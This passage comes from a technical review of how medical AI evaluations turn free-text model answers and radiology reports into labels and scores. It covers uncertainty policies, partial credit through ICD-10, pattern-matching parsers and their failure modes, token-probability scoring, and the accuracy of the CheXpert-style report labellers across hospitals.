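Two descriptions can also differ in specificity. "Pneumonia" and "right lower lobe consolidation" might refer to the same white patch on an X-ray. Consolidation means that a substance such as pus, fluid or blood has filled the lung's air spaces. The second description is more specific about the location but less specific about the cause, so neither implies the other. "Lung opacity" is broader still. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists who labelled X-rays without the patient's history could differ over whether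 to use the broad term or a specific one.

This is hard partly because label sets often mix findings, which are visible in the image, with diseases, which a doctor infers. Irvin and colleagues included pneumonia among their 14 labels even though they considered it a clinical diagnosis. An extractor then has to determine what one implies about the other. As Rabaey and colleagues point out, "no pneumonia" doesn't mean "no opacity". A report of congestive heart failure, however, usually implies an enlarged heart. When Rabaey and colleagues added the findings that had a likelihood above 80% given each stated diagnosis, the number of findings in their reports rose by a third. Some of those additions will be wrong for particular patients.

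A label may omit laterality, the side of the body a finding is on. *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining* (Tayebi Arasteh, Misera and colleagues, 2024) compares six chest X-ray datasets. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR have one label for pleural effusion, while UKA-CXR, from a German hospital, has separate labels for left and right. If a model reports a right effusion in a patient with a left one, that report counts as correct under the first scheme and as two errors under the second.

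### "Not mentioned" does not mean "absent"

Evaluations usually need a yes or a no, so they often treat a finding the radiologist never mentioned as ruled out. In *VisualCheXbert*, for example, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) converted blank labels to negative ones. *Data extraction from free-text stroke CT reports using GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B* calls this a "closed-world" assumption, meaning that anything not stated is assumed to be false.

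Reports often omit findings that are visible in the image, because radiologists write to answer a clinical question rather than list everything they see. Olatunji, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports*, had one group of radiologists label 1,000 chest X-rays and another label the matching reports. The first group saw medical devices or foreign bodies in 186 images, but only 81 reports mentioned them. When a report did mention one, the image readers agreed 98% of the time. Radiologists also tended to leave out unchanged findings and signs of ageing, such as spinal arthritis, that were unrelated to the reason for the scan.

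Jain and colleagues give an example from intensive care. The image readers saw an enlarged heart, but the report did not mention it because it was not clinically relevant for that group of patients, so the label became "negative".

Omissions from reports don't explain every disagreement between reports and images. Fytas and colleagues found that 469 of 794 findings (59%) that radiologists marked as present on images were negative in the labels from reports. In the other direction, 245 of 618 findings that were positive in the reports were negative on the images, which omission can't explain. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026) examines 12 knee MRI cases in which experts saw a Baker's cyst, a fluid-filled swelling behind the knee. Three of the reports explicitly stated that there was no cyst.

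Some blanks come from the labelling procedure. Reports often have a detailed Findings section and a short Impression that summarises it. The labels in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) come from the Impression whenever there is one, so a finding mentioned only in the Findings section gets no label. When Fytas and colleagues had radiologists label the two sections separately, the average kappa between the two sets of labels was only 0.31, even though the same radiologist had written both sections.

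Instructions to annotators can have a similar effect. Radiologists labelling reports for the CheXpert test set marked only the most specific condition and left broader ones blank. Jain and colleagues think this explains much of the disagreement between image labels and report labels for "enlarged cardiomediastinum", a broader label than "enlarged heart". In 223 of 500 studies, the image was labelled positive for it and the report negative.

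The opposite mistake is to treat a symptom as absent because the text doesn't mention it. In one of Singh's cases, a woman with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the language model listed seven symptoms as absent, six of which the case report had not explicitly denied. These false denials lowered the program's score for the correct diagnosis to −0.024, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score rose to 0.073 after a researcher removed them.

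The omission of a finding is even harder to interpret in a model's text than in a radiologist's report. The model may have failed to detect the finding, left it out as unimportant, or followed an instruction to be brief.

### One answer, four scores

Suppose a model writes the following about a chest X-ray:

"The changes in the right lower lobe are probably pneumonia. Atelectasis could also explain them. There is no pleural effusion. The heart is borderline enlarged."

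Atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung. The label set has four entries, and a careful labeller would mark pneumonia, atelectasis and enlarged heart "uncertain" and effusion "absent". The evaluators then need a policy for the uncertain labels. The table shows the results of four policies, first for a patient who has only pneumonia and then for one who has only atelectasis.

| Policy | Findings scored as present | Correct if pneumonia | Correct if atelectasis |
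|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain counts as positive | Pneumonia, atelectasis, enlarged heart | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Uncertain counts as negative | None | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Uncertain cases excluded | None (only effusion is scored) | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| First-named diagnosis only | Pneumonia | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

For the patient with pneumonia, the same four sentences score from 50% to 100%, depending on how uncertain labels are handled. Counting them as negative gives a higher accuracy than counting them as positive, even though it discards the correct diagnosis. Excluding them gives 100%, because the only statement left to score is an easy one that the model was sure about.

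The first three policies also give the same score whichever disease the patient has, because they treat "probably" and "could also" alike. Only the first-named policy gives a higher score when the model prefers the right diagnosis, but that score depends on word order. If the model had written "Atelectasis is possible, but pneumonia is more likely", it would have scored 2 of 4 for the patient with pneumonia.

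If the reference label for the first patient's borderline heart were "enlarged", the first policy would score 3 of 4 and the second 2 of 4, which would reverse their order. Olatunji and colleagues found that radiologists writing reports may mention a borderline heart with caveats, while those labelling images tend to ignore it.

Scores vary similarly in real datasets. Jain and colleagues compared a radiologist's labels for 500 reports with labels from the images. For atelectasis, F1 was 0.230 if every uncertain label counted as a disagreement and 0.595 if every one counted as an agreement. These are the worst and best cases, so the F1 under any fixed policy would fall between them.

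Excluding uncertain mentions affects some diseases far more than others. In the reports that Rabaey and colleagues studied, 49% of pneumonia mentions were tentative, compared with 1% of pneumothorax mentions. An evaluation that excluded tentative mentions would lose about half of those for pneumonia, probably including many of the difficult ones.

A less crude option is to record which way the uncertainty leans. For one set of image labels, Irvin and colleagues had radiologists choose between "uncertain likely" and "uncertain unlikely", then counted the first as positive and the second as negative. This would handle "probably pneumonia" in the example above well, but someone would still have to decide which way "could also" and "borderline" lean.

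### What should a near match earn?

A list of 14 findings is too short for open questions that could have thousands of answers. Evaluators can instead map each answer to an ontology, a vocabulary that records which terms are broader or narrower. Lim and colleagues used ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. They searched for codes with embeddings similar to the answer's, then had a language model choose among them. On 101 diagnoses that clinicians had coded by hand, the search alone picked the right code for 71.3%, and adding the language model raised this to 93.1%. The remaining wrong codes were all in the correct broader category.

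Lim and colleagues then give partial credit by comparing each code together with all the categories above it. For example, if the correct answer is J11.1, a form of influenza, the comparison uses four entries: J11.1 itself, J11 (influenza), J09–J18 (influenza and pneumonia) and J00–J99 (respiratory diseases).

- If the model answers "pneumonia" (J18.9), two of its four entries match. Precision and recall are both 50%, so F1 is 50%.
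- If it answers "influenza" (J11), all three of its entries match, and they cover three of the four correct ones. F1 is 86%.
- If it answers "migraine", nothing matches and F1 is 0%.

This is more informative than marking all three answers wrong, but it gives the same score to answers that are too narrow and answers that are too broad. If the correct answer is J11 and the model answers J11.1, F1 is also 86%, even though the added detail may be false, while an answer that is too broad is true but incomplete. The tree also measures medical similarity imperfectly. ICD-10 files tuberculosis under infectious diseases, so a model that confuses it with pneumonia gets no credit, even though the two can look alike on an X-ray.

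The choice of metric can change how models rank. MediPhi, a small medical model, ranked 20th of 22 when Lim and colleagues checked whether the correct diagnosis was among its five suggestions. It ranked 2nd under their hierarchical F1, which gives partial credit. They conclude that the usual metric undervalues specialised models. They may be right, but hierarchical F1 also compares the whole list of suggestions with a reference list, so partial credit may not explain the whole change in rank.

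Other evaluations score near matches differently. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) gives full credit for the category directly above the correct rare disease. *MTDiag* (2026) treats a broader code for a heart attack as under-specified rather than categorically wrong. Language-model judges also have to score near matches, often without a written rule.

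A sensible rule would give a broader answer full credit only if it leads to the same treatment. "Stroke" is too broad for a bleed in the brain, because the clot-dissolving drugs that help in other strokes could kill this patient. Reporting exact and approximate matches separately also helps. Singh did this for 500 cases, with a model suggesting five diagnoses for each. The correct diagnosis appeared word for word in 6.6% of cases. A suggestion had substantial word overlap with it in 34.4%, and a sufficiently similar embedding in 75.2%. In 208 cases the embedding was the only evidence of a match, and Singh notes that only an expert could tell how many of those were real synonyms.

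### Would a better extractor solve the problem?

A better extractor would solve part of the problem, because many of the errors above have a clear right answer. Nobody who reads "denies hemoptysis" thinks that the patient is coughing up blood, and a good enough extractor wouldn't make that mistake either. If the remaining difficulties were like this, competent people would agree on the labels.

Radiologists often agree on how to label a report. In a study by Fytas and colleagues, two radiologists labelled the same 650 chest X-ray reports, with a kappa between 0.80 and 0.94 on the four findings analysed. *Who labels best?* reports a kappa of 0.985 among eight radiologists who labelled CT reports on pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lung. The hospital had a template for these reports, which presumably left less room for interpretation.

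Doctors agree less when the task involves more judgement. Rabaey and colleagues asked six doctors which of two hedging phrases expressed more certainty, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.72. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists assigned risk categories to chest X-ray reports written by a model and chose the same category for 55% of them (kappa 0.303). In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (Paschali, Aali and colleagues, 2026), two trainee radiologists judged 105 summaries for lost facts, altered certainty and invented content. Scored against each other, their judgements had a macro-F1 of 0.53.

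These last two studies required more than a diagnosis, so they probably overstate how often readers would disagree about a simple label. The high figures may understate that disagreement, because they come from radiologists' reports, which may be easier to label than a model's reasoning.

Annotators can also reach agreement by adopting a rule. Two physicians who labelled Japanese reports for *Automated Detection of Cancer-Suspicious Findings in Japanese Radiology Reports* often disagreed at first, but agreed more after the researchers refined the guidelines. *CLEAR* (2025) describes cautious radiologists who choose "uncertain" where their colleagues choose "positive". Depending on how it is written, a guideline can make them agree on either label. The text doesn't settle whether "probably pneumonia" counts as positive, so evaluators have to decide, and a better extractor can only apply their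 decision more consistently.

Two readers who agree on how to label a report can also both be wrong about the patient. In the study by Fytas and colleagues, the two report readers agreed most on consolidation (kappa 0.94), but that was also the finding where their labels agreed least with those from the images (kappa about 0.22).

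## How do pattern-matching parsers work, and when do they fail?

A parser tries its text patterns in a fixed order and returns the label for the first match, without interpreting the response. This makes parsers fast, almost free to run and perfectly repeatable, and anyone can read their rules. But their results depend on how a model words its answer, so two models that reach the same diagnoses can get very different scores.

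### One parser, rule by rule

Lotfinia and colleagues published the full rules they used to score yes-or-no answers about chest X-rays. Their parser tries the rules in this order:

1. If the model reasons before it answers, take the last line that contains text. Return Yes if that line is "yes", "yeah", "correct", "true", "present" or "positive", and No if it is "no", "not", "absent", "negative", "false" or "incorrect".
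2. For every model, compare the first word of the output with the same two lists.
3. If the model does not reason first, search its whole output for 23 phrases that usually signal a refusal, such as "need to see", "cannot determine" and "please provide". If one of them appears, record an abstention.
4. Search the first 60 characters for a free-standing "yes" or "no", and accept it if the other word does not also appear there.
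5. Sort what is left. An output with no text is "empty", one that ran into the length limit is "truncated", and anything else is "unparsed". (A reasoning model's leftover output counts as an abstention if its last line contains one of the refusal phrases and it stopped before the limit. Otherwise it counts as truncated.)

The table applies these rules to five invented answers to the question "Is pleural effusion present?", all written as if by a model that does not reason first.

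| Response | Rule that decides | Parser's result | What a doctor would understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, there is a small left effusion." | First word | Yes | Yes |
| "No change in the small left effusion." | First word | No | Yes |
| "There is no pneumothorax. Fluid blunts the left costophrenic angle." | First 60 characters | No | Yes |
| "I cannot see an effusion." | Refusal phrase "cannot see" | Abstention | No |
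| "The blunted left costophrenic angle suggests a small effusion." | None | Unparsed | Probably yes |

The parser gets only the first of these five right, though all are ordinary ways to write about an X-ray, and "no change" is a stock phrase in follow-up reports.

Errors like these were rare in the main test, where Lotfinia and colleagues asked for a one-word answer and limited most of the models to ten tokens. So the parser was reliable there mainly because the prompt was strict.

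DeepSeek-R1-7B, the only reasoning model, was harder to control. The parser took the answer from the last line, as intended, in all but two of its 2,392 responses. In those two, the parser took a "No" from near the start of the reasoning, where the model was quoting the report sentence it had been asked to check.

### Loud and silent failures

When a parser returns no label, the failure shows up in the count of unparsed outputs, and someone can read those responses to find out what went wrong. A wrong label, like the one returned for "No change in the small left effusion", is harder to notice because it looks like any other answer.

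Some evaluations include a parse-success rate, the share of responses from which the parser obtained a label. This rate shows how often the parser found no label, but not how often it extracted the wrong one. A parser that returned "No" for every response would have a parse-success rate of 100%.

Looser rules tend to hide failures by returning a label that may be wrong where a stricter parser would return none. DeepSeek-R1-7B left 156 questions without a label, nearly all because it was still reasoning when it reached its limit of 2,048 tokens. Lotfinia and colleagues tried two remedies. Their permissive parser, which takes the first yes or no anywhere in the response, found a label in all 156. Rerunning the truncated cases with a limit of 8,192 tokens let the model finish almost all of them, giving a parse-success rate of 99.8%.

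The permissive parser extracted labels from more responses, but its labels were less accurate. The published accuracies imply that the extra labels were right about 39% of the time, compared with about 54% for the answers the model gave when it could finish. This is unsurprising, because a "no" taken from the middle of an argument often isn't the conclusion.

There is better evidence outside medicine of how much each kind of failure lowers measured accuracy. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 language models on 15 general benchmarks of knowledge, reading and mathematics, prompting them to finish with "Final answer:" and the answer. They compared pattern-based scores with a large language model's judgments, which matched those of human annotators 97.5% of the time. They also separated the accuracy lost when the parser found no answer from the accuracy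 lost when the program compared the extracted answer with the reference.

| Model and task | Points lost because no answer was found | Points lost in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | 0.5 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B, answers taken from a passage | 0.0 | 28.7 |

Llama-3 70B got the format wrong in over 60% of its mathematics answers, which a check of the parse-success rate would reveal. That check would miss the problem in the other two rows, which lost almost as much. Qwen-3 32B fell about 18 places in a ranking of 36 models. Often the model followed the format, and the comparison failed only because it wrote more than the bare answer.

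Comparing answers is a separate step from parsing, but evaluators usually run both in a single program whose users see only the final score. Most of these errors lowered scores, but a few raised them. For example, the comparison step added 1.7 points to the smallest Llama-3 model's multiple-choice score.

### How often do medical models give a parseable answer?

Whether a pattern-matching parser fails depends heavily on the model. *Beyond Medical Diagnostics* (Trinh, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on questions about the position, size and volume of organs and tumours in CT scans. The multiple-choice questions had four options, and models were prompted to return only the final answer, in the form "Answer: A".

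The parser looks for that form first and, if it is missing, accepts any free-standing option letter, in upper or lower case. This fallback is risky in English because "a" is also a word. If a model wrote "The tumour is a few centimetres below the liver, so C", a parser that takes the first match would return A.

Eight of the models, including Qwen3-VL 8B and GPT-5.4, gave a parseable answer every time. The medical models did worse as a group, although some had no trouble. The last column of the table below shows accuracy on parseable answers alone, calculated by dividing the reported accuracy by the parse-success rate. This assumes that Trinh and colleagues counted unparseable answers as wrong, as their scoring rule implies.

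| Model | Parseable answers | Reported accuracy | Accuracy on parseable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 100% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| HealthGPT-XL32 | 98.03% | 62.4% | 63.7% |
| M3D | 34.89% | 21.9% | 62.8% |
| Med-VLM R1 | 18.60% | 6.1% | 33.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 15.97% | 1.7% | 10.4% |

Trinh and colleagues attribute the scores of HuatuoGPT-Vision and Med-VLM R1, which are far below the 25% expected from guessing, to poor spatial understanding. But the parser found so few answers in HuatuoGPT-Vision's responses that the model could not have scored above 16% even if all of them had been right. A model that guessed at random in the required format would easily have scored higher. The paper's appendix acknowledges that low parse rates confound accuracy comparisons.

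M3D scored below chance overall, but on parseable answers it was about as accurate as HealthGPT-XL32, the best model in the study. This doesn't show that the two are equally good, because M3D may have given parseable answers mostly to easier questions. It scored only 0.1% on questions about direction, so it probably gave hardly any parseable answers to those. HuatuoGPT-Vision's accuracy of 10% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so some of the few labels the parser found may have been wrong.

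A model's parse-success rate also varies with the type of question. GLM-4.1V-9B gave parseable answers to 50.25% of the multiple-choice questions and to 99.99% of the questions that asked for a volume in cubic centimetres. For Qwen3.5 9B, the rates were 73.15% and 13.40%.

Text-only medical tasks have the same problem. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, asked 15 models whether clinical notes in English, Chinese or Japanese contained a medical error. The models had to answer in four lines: the evidence, an analysis, a confidence level, and "Error: Yes" or "Error: No". Some outputs contained extra text, lacked the verdict or broke the structure.

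Rules written for English may also need changes for other languages. A search for a free-standing word relies on spaces or punctuation around it, but Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words. A fixed verdict line avoids this problem, which still affects the evidence line. Zhang and Beheshti compared words in English to check whether a model had cited the right sentence, but had to compare characters in Chinese and Japanese.

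### What should happen to responses without a label?

Evaluators can count responses the parser can't match as wrong, leave them out, or report them separately. An experiment by McLaughlin and colleagues shows that this choice can affect a model's score more than its medical ability does. Besides requesting descriptions, they asked two general models, LLaVA and Gemma, and their medical counterparts, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, direct questions about the same four diseases. They asked about each image in six ways, with and without the instruction to answer in one word, and collected 19,200 responses in total.

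GPT-5.1, a language model rather than a pattern-matching parser, sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and refused. "Refused" included any response without a clear label, whether it was a vague answer or a real refusal. Researchers who use a parser must also decide how to count the outputs it can't parse.

The table shows Gemma's results with the one-word instruction on the 100 chest X-rays, half of them positive. McLaughlin and colleagues calculated F1 once excluding refusals and once counting them as wrong.

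| Question | Correct | Incorrect | Refused | F1, refusals excluded | F1, refusals wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the image contain pneumonia? | 15 | 1 | 84 | 93 | 15 |
| The same, with a list of signs to consider | 41 | 14 | 45 | 81 | 45 |
| A) Pneumonia B) No pneumonia | 56 | 38 | 6 | 72 | 67 |
| Is the image abnormal? | 51 | 39 | 10 | 70 | 63 |
| Is the image normal? | 56 | 44 | 0 | 69 | 69 |
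| A) No pneumonia B) Pneumonia | 52 | 47 | 1 | 68 | 67 |

The first question has either the best or the worst score in the table, depending on how refusals are treated. The score of 93 is based on only 16 X-rays. Judging from the counts, Gemma correctly found pneumonia in seven, correctly ruled it out in eight, and made one mistake.

Whether refusals are left out or counted as wrong also determines which model scores higher. MedGemma refused only one X-ray when asked the first question, so its F1 drops only from 62 to 61 when refusals are counted as wrong. Gemma scores 31 points higher than MedGemma if refusals are left out, but 46 points lower if they are counted as wrong.

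The wording affected accuracy as well as refusals. When McLaughlin and colleagues swapped the order of the two options, MedGemma's correct answers rose from 56 to 75 and its F1 from 21 to 67. A model can also be useless even when all its outputs can be parsed. LLaVA-Med never refused, but it got exactly 50 of the 100 X-rays right on each of the six questions, which is what a model would get by giving the same answer every time.

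Counting responses without a label as wrong makes sense if the question is how useful the system would be as it stands, since a doctor gets nothing from a response without an answer. But it also penalizes a model for correctly declining to answer. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-rays with a photograph of a cat, Gemma-4-26B wrote "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest" 1,562 times. Under this rule, a model that confidently ruled out pneumonia from the same photograph would often have scored better.

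Leaving out unparseable answers shows how accurate a model is when it does answer, but it rewards models that answer only easy questions and scores each model on a different set of cases. Trinh and colleagues used this rule for the volume questions. Qwen3.5 9B scored 30.9 out of 100 based on 13% of the questions, while HealthGPT-XL32 scored 31.1 based on all of them. If unparseable estimates had scored zero, Qwen3.5 would have had about 4.

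Excluding unparseable responses loses even more data when cases come in pairs. Zhang and Beheshti matched each note containing an error with a corrected version, and dropped the pair if either response was unparseable. If 10% of responses failed to parse at random, this rule would remove 19% of the pairs. To check for bias, they also filled in the missing verdicts at random, using each model's overall accuracy. This check is reasonable, but it assumes that the notes with unparseable responses were no harder than the others.

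Reporting outputs with no extracted answer separately is the best of the three rules, because readers can then calculate the score under either of the other two. It works best when the report also says why each answer is missing. A truncated output usually means that the evaluators set the limit too low, an unparsed one suggests a problem with the format or the parser, and only an abstention means that the model declined to answer. Truncation and abstention are easy to confuse. When Lotfinia and colleagues asked Gemma-4-26B about X-rays without providing any, 2,103 outputs reached the ten-token limit with no answer. Raising the limit to 64 tokens showed that the model was declining to answer.

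The number of missing labels limits what the true score can be, whatever the reason they are missing. M3D's accuracy on the CT questions must be between 21.9%, if all its unparseable answers were wrong, and 87.0%, if they were all right. This range assumes that the parser extracted the other labels correctly, which counting the missing ones can't confirm.

### Asking for one word

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to answer in one word, which often works well. In McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment, this instruction reduced LLaVA's average refusal rate over the four diseases from 72% to 0%, and MedGemma's from 38% to 1%. It did not help Gemma, which refused 20% of the time without the instruction and 22% with it.

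Lotfinia and colleagues also tried a shorter prompt that ended in "Yes or No." but didn't ask for a single word. On 452 X-rays, Qwen3-VL-32B still answered every question. Gemma-4-26B answered 54.2%, and Mistral-Small-4-119B answered 0.2%, mostly because Mistral's explanations ran into the length limit. The parser counted seven answers (1.5%) from LLaVA-Med-7B, but all seven were the "chest No." error described earlier.

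The averages reported by McLaughlin and colleagues give little sign that the instruction makes models less accurate by forcing them to guess when they would otherwise refuse. Among the responses that gave an answer, LLaVA was right about 61% of the time without the instruction and 58% with it. MedGemma's refusals apparently didn't help it avoid mistakes, since it was right about 57% of the time without the instruction and 68% with it.

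Requiring a one-word answer discards the findings, the alternative diagnoses and any stated uncertainty, which were the reasons to ask for prose. It also prevents a model from writing out its reasoning before it answers, so the evaluation may measure a weaker version of the model than the one people use.

### Asking for a form

A compromise is to let the model write freely but require the answer in a fixed place, such as a final line or a field in JSON, a standard text format for labelled data. Zhang and Beheshti's four-line output does this, with the evidence and analysis before the verdict. This keeps the reasoning, but the model has to follow the format, and the answer can contradict the text around it.

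A required output format can also change the answer. The clearest example comes from outside medicine. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, October 2026) re-examined a benchmark of 2,500 computer-generated faces, which four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. One of the benchmark's prompts requires a JSON object with exactly 25 emotions. The evaluation program discards any reply with a different number and asks again, up to 20 times. A model that detects only three emotions in a face must therefore list 22 others for its reply to be accepted.

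With that prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts no better than chance on the five emotions the experts agreed on most (a weighted kappa of −0.001). With another prompt, which gave examples and didn't fix the number of emotions, it named about five per face and its kappa was 0.432. The prompts differed in several ways, so the fixed number may not explain the whole gap. Gemini 2.0 Flash did well even with the first prompt because it didn't keep to the required number. The retries guarantee that every reply can be parsed, even if its content is wrong.

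A medical form that required "present" or "absent" for each of 14 findings could cause similar trouble, because the model would have to choose an answer even for findings it would never otherwise have mentioned. Allowing "uncertain" and "not assessed" would probably help.

### Reading the probability of "yes"

The third remedy bypasses the text. Before a model writes its first token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write. Lotfinia and colleagues add up the probabilities of the tokens that spell "yes", do the same for "no", and calculate

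$$P(\text{Yes}) = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 36% and "no" a probability of 4%, then P(Yes) is 0.36 / 0.40 = 90%. This calculation gives a result whenever either word has some probability, so almost no outputs go unparsed. But the other 60% in this example went to words such as "The", so the model was more likely to start a sentence than to answer yes or no, and P(Yes) doesn't reflect what that sentence would have said.

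Hallmen and colleagues found a large benefit on the faces when they tested eleven openly available models on the same five emotions. The models' written ratings had an average kappa of 0.425 with an individual expert, below the 0.468 between two experts. The average rose to 0.553 when the researchers asked a separate yes/no question about each emotion and used the probability of "yes". About half of the gain came from asking about one emotion at a time, and the rest from using the probability. On photographs of real people the gain was small and varied between models, so the result may not generalise even within this field.

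These probabilities can also be low even when the label applies. For one face, a model gave "elation" a probability of 1.1%, which was higher than for 84% of the other faces. Three of the four experts had seen some elation in that face, so a 50% cut-off would have missed it. Hallmen and colleagues instead converted each model's ranking of the faces into ratings, using the experts' ratings of half the images to set the scale for the other half. A medical evaluation would similarly need some labelled cases to choose a cut-off.

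The medical evidence is less encouraging. Lotfinia and colleagues measured how well P(Yes) separated X-rays with and without each finding. The AUC was between 0.66 and 0.76 for the systems that use the image, but only 0.53 for LLaVA-Med-7B, which answers yes to everything, so its probabilities were barely more informative than its answers. Except for DeepSeek-R1-7B, which had no usable probability, the language models were also overconfident, with an average confidence between 83% and 98% on their wrong answers.

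DeepSeek-R1-7B had none because its first token belongs to its reasoning rather than its answer, and the same applies to any model that reasons first. Evaluators also need access to the token probabilities, which is one reason Lotfinia and colleagues tested no closed commercial systems. The method measures only how a model responds to a direct question, which can differ greatly from what it would write unprompted. HuluMed-7B, the CT model described earlier, identified most findings when asked about each one but mentioned few of them in its reports.

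## How accurate are report labellers, and does their accuracy carry over between datasets?

A model that drafts radiology reports has to be tested on the reports themselves, so single-word answers and token probabilities are of little use. Evaluators usually score the reports with a report labeller. Report labellers also produced the reference labels in several of the largest chest X-ray datasets, so a score can contain labeller errors in the reference labels as well as in the labels extracted from the model's reports.

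Labeller accuracy carries over unevenly between datasets. A tool that detects a clearly stated finding in one hospital's reports usually detects it in another's. Findings that a report states with uncertainty are much harder to label, and a change in label definitions can reduce accuracy more than a change of hospital.

### From rules to language models

Irvin and colleagues built the CheXpert labeller in 2019 from hand-written rules. It works in three stages:

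1. It searches the report's Impression for phrases that radiologists had listed for each finding. For pneumothorax, these include "pneumothoraces" and "ptx".
2. It classifies each mention. Other software first works out the grammar of the sentence, and then rules test for uncertainty, for negation, and for uncertainty again. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive.
3. It combines the mentions. One positive mention makes the finding positive. Failing that, one uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and failing that, one negative mention makes it negative. A finding without any mention stays blank.

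The label "No Finding" works differently. The labeller assigns it whenever it has marked no disease as positive or uncertain.

Irvin and colleagues show the labeller's output for a report that describes a "diffuse reticular pattern", which could come from an unusual infection or old scarring. The labeller marked lung opacity as positive and pneumonia as uncertain. It also marked fracture as positive because the report mentioned old rib fractures. The fracture label is correct under the rules, but a doctor looking for a new injury would want to know that the fractures were old.

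The second generation of labellers replaced the rules with BERT, a small neural network for reading text. *CheXbert* (2020) trained it first on labels produced by the older rules, then on a smaller set of expert labels. The first step provides many examples without manual labelling, and the second can correct some of the mistakes the network learned from them.

Both tools are old, but their labels are still in use. The CheXpert rules labelled the 224,316 X-rays in the CheXpert dataset and the 377,110 in MIMIC-CXR. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) reissued the CheXpert dataset with its reports and included labels from both tools.

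The third generation of labellers uses large language models, which can label a report from written instructions alone. Hospitals often can't send reports to an outside company, so some researchers train a small model that runs locally, using labels from a larger model or an older tool.

### What the scores measure

Developers usually report three F1 scores for each finding. Mention F1 measures how well the tool detects that a report discusses the finding, whether the report calls it present, absent or uncertain. Negation F1 and uncertainty F1 measure how well the tool identifies the finding as absent or uncertain. A mention F1 of 97% therefore doesn't mean that 97% of the extracted diagnoses are correct.

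The table shows how the CheXpert rules scored on three sets of reports. The first comes from Stanford, where Irvin and colleagues developed the rules. The second comes from a Boston hospital and was used in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*. The third comes from *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset*, for which Reis, de Paiva and colleagues (2022) adapted the rules to Portuguese. A dash means that the score doesn't apply or the researchers couldn't calculate it.

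| Finding | Mention F1: Stanford | Boston | Brazil | Uncertainty F1: Stanford | Boston | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 99.6% | 97.3% | 92.5% | 70.7% | 51.1% | 30.8% |
| Pneumothorax | 100.0% | 97.0% | 100.0% | 76.2% | 16.7% | 100.0% |
| Atelectasis | 99.8% | 94.4% | 93.1% | 93.6% | 40.0% | 33.3% |
| Pneumonia | 99.2% | 95.6% | 76.2% | 81.7% | 47.3% | 80.0% |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 93.5% | 46.2% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 6.9% | – |
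| No Finding | 76.9% | 53.1% | 82.1% | – | – | – |

For most findings, the labeller still detected mentions well in the Boston reports, but its scores for detecting uncertainty fell sharply. The radiologist who checked these reports considered 62 of them uncertain about pneumonia. The labeller marked 35 of those as uncertain, along with about 51 that the radiologist did not consider uncertain. These errors matter because MIMIC-CXR has more uncertain labels for pneumonia (17,789) than positive ones (15,769).

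Some of these scores are based on very few cases. Only one Boston report described an enlarged cardiomediastinum as uncertain. The perfect Brazilian scores for pneumothorax probably come from about ten reports, since roughly 1% of the images in that dataset have a positive or negative label for it.

MIMIC-CXR also has labels from a second tool, NegBio, which disagreed with the CheXpert rules in at most 2.6% of reports for any finding. This agreement is limited evidence of accuracy because both tools used the same list of phrases to find mentions, so both would miss a finding described by a phrase that isn't on the list.

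### Why "No Finding" looks so different

The label that marks a normal X-ray has the lowest mention score at Stanford and one of the lowest in Boston. It is prone to error because it depends on all the other labels. If the labeller misses the only abnormality in a report, or if that abnormality is not on its list, it wrongly marks the X-ray as normal.

The drop from 76.9% at Stanford to 53.1% in Boston may reflect the mix of reports rather than much worse labelling. The Boston test set was chosen to include many abnormal reports, and only 30 of its 687 were normal. The labeller marked about 68 reports as "No Finding", and 26 of those were normal. It therefore found 87% of the normal reports and wrongly marked about 6% of the abnormal ones as "No Finding".

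Those error rates would produce very different F1 scores in sets with more normal reports:

| Share of normal reports | F1 with the same error rates |
|---|---|
| 4% (the Boston test) | 53% |
| 9% (the labeller's estimate for Stanford) | 69% |
| 33% (the labeller's estimate for all of MIMIC-CXR) | 87% |

If the abnormal reports in the Boston test were about as hard to label as ordinary ones, prevalence could explain about two-thirds of the gap between the two hospitals.

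The Brazilian score shows the opposite effect. Its F1 of 82.1% is the highest of the three, but it is high largely because normal X-rays were common. Only 70% of the reports that the tool called normal were actually normal. In the full dataset, 71% of images carry the "normal" label. If the 1,000 test reports were typical of that dataset, the tool must have called roughly 40% of the abnormal reports normal, compared with 6% in Boston.

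### Language and reporting style

Adapting rules to a new language takes more than translation. Reis and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the words that signal negation or doubt, then had three Brazilian radiologists correct the list and add expressions. Two radiologists checked the labels on 1,000 reports and corrected any errors. Reviewers who start from a tool's answers may miss some errors, so the scores could be slightly too high.

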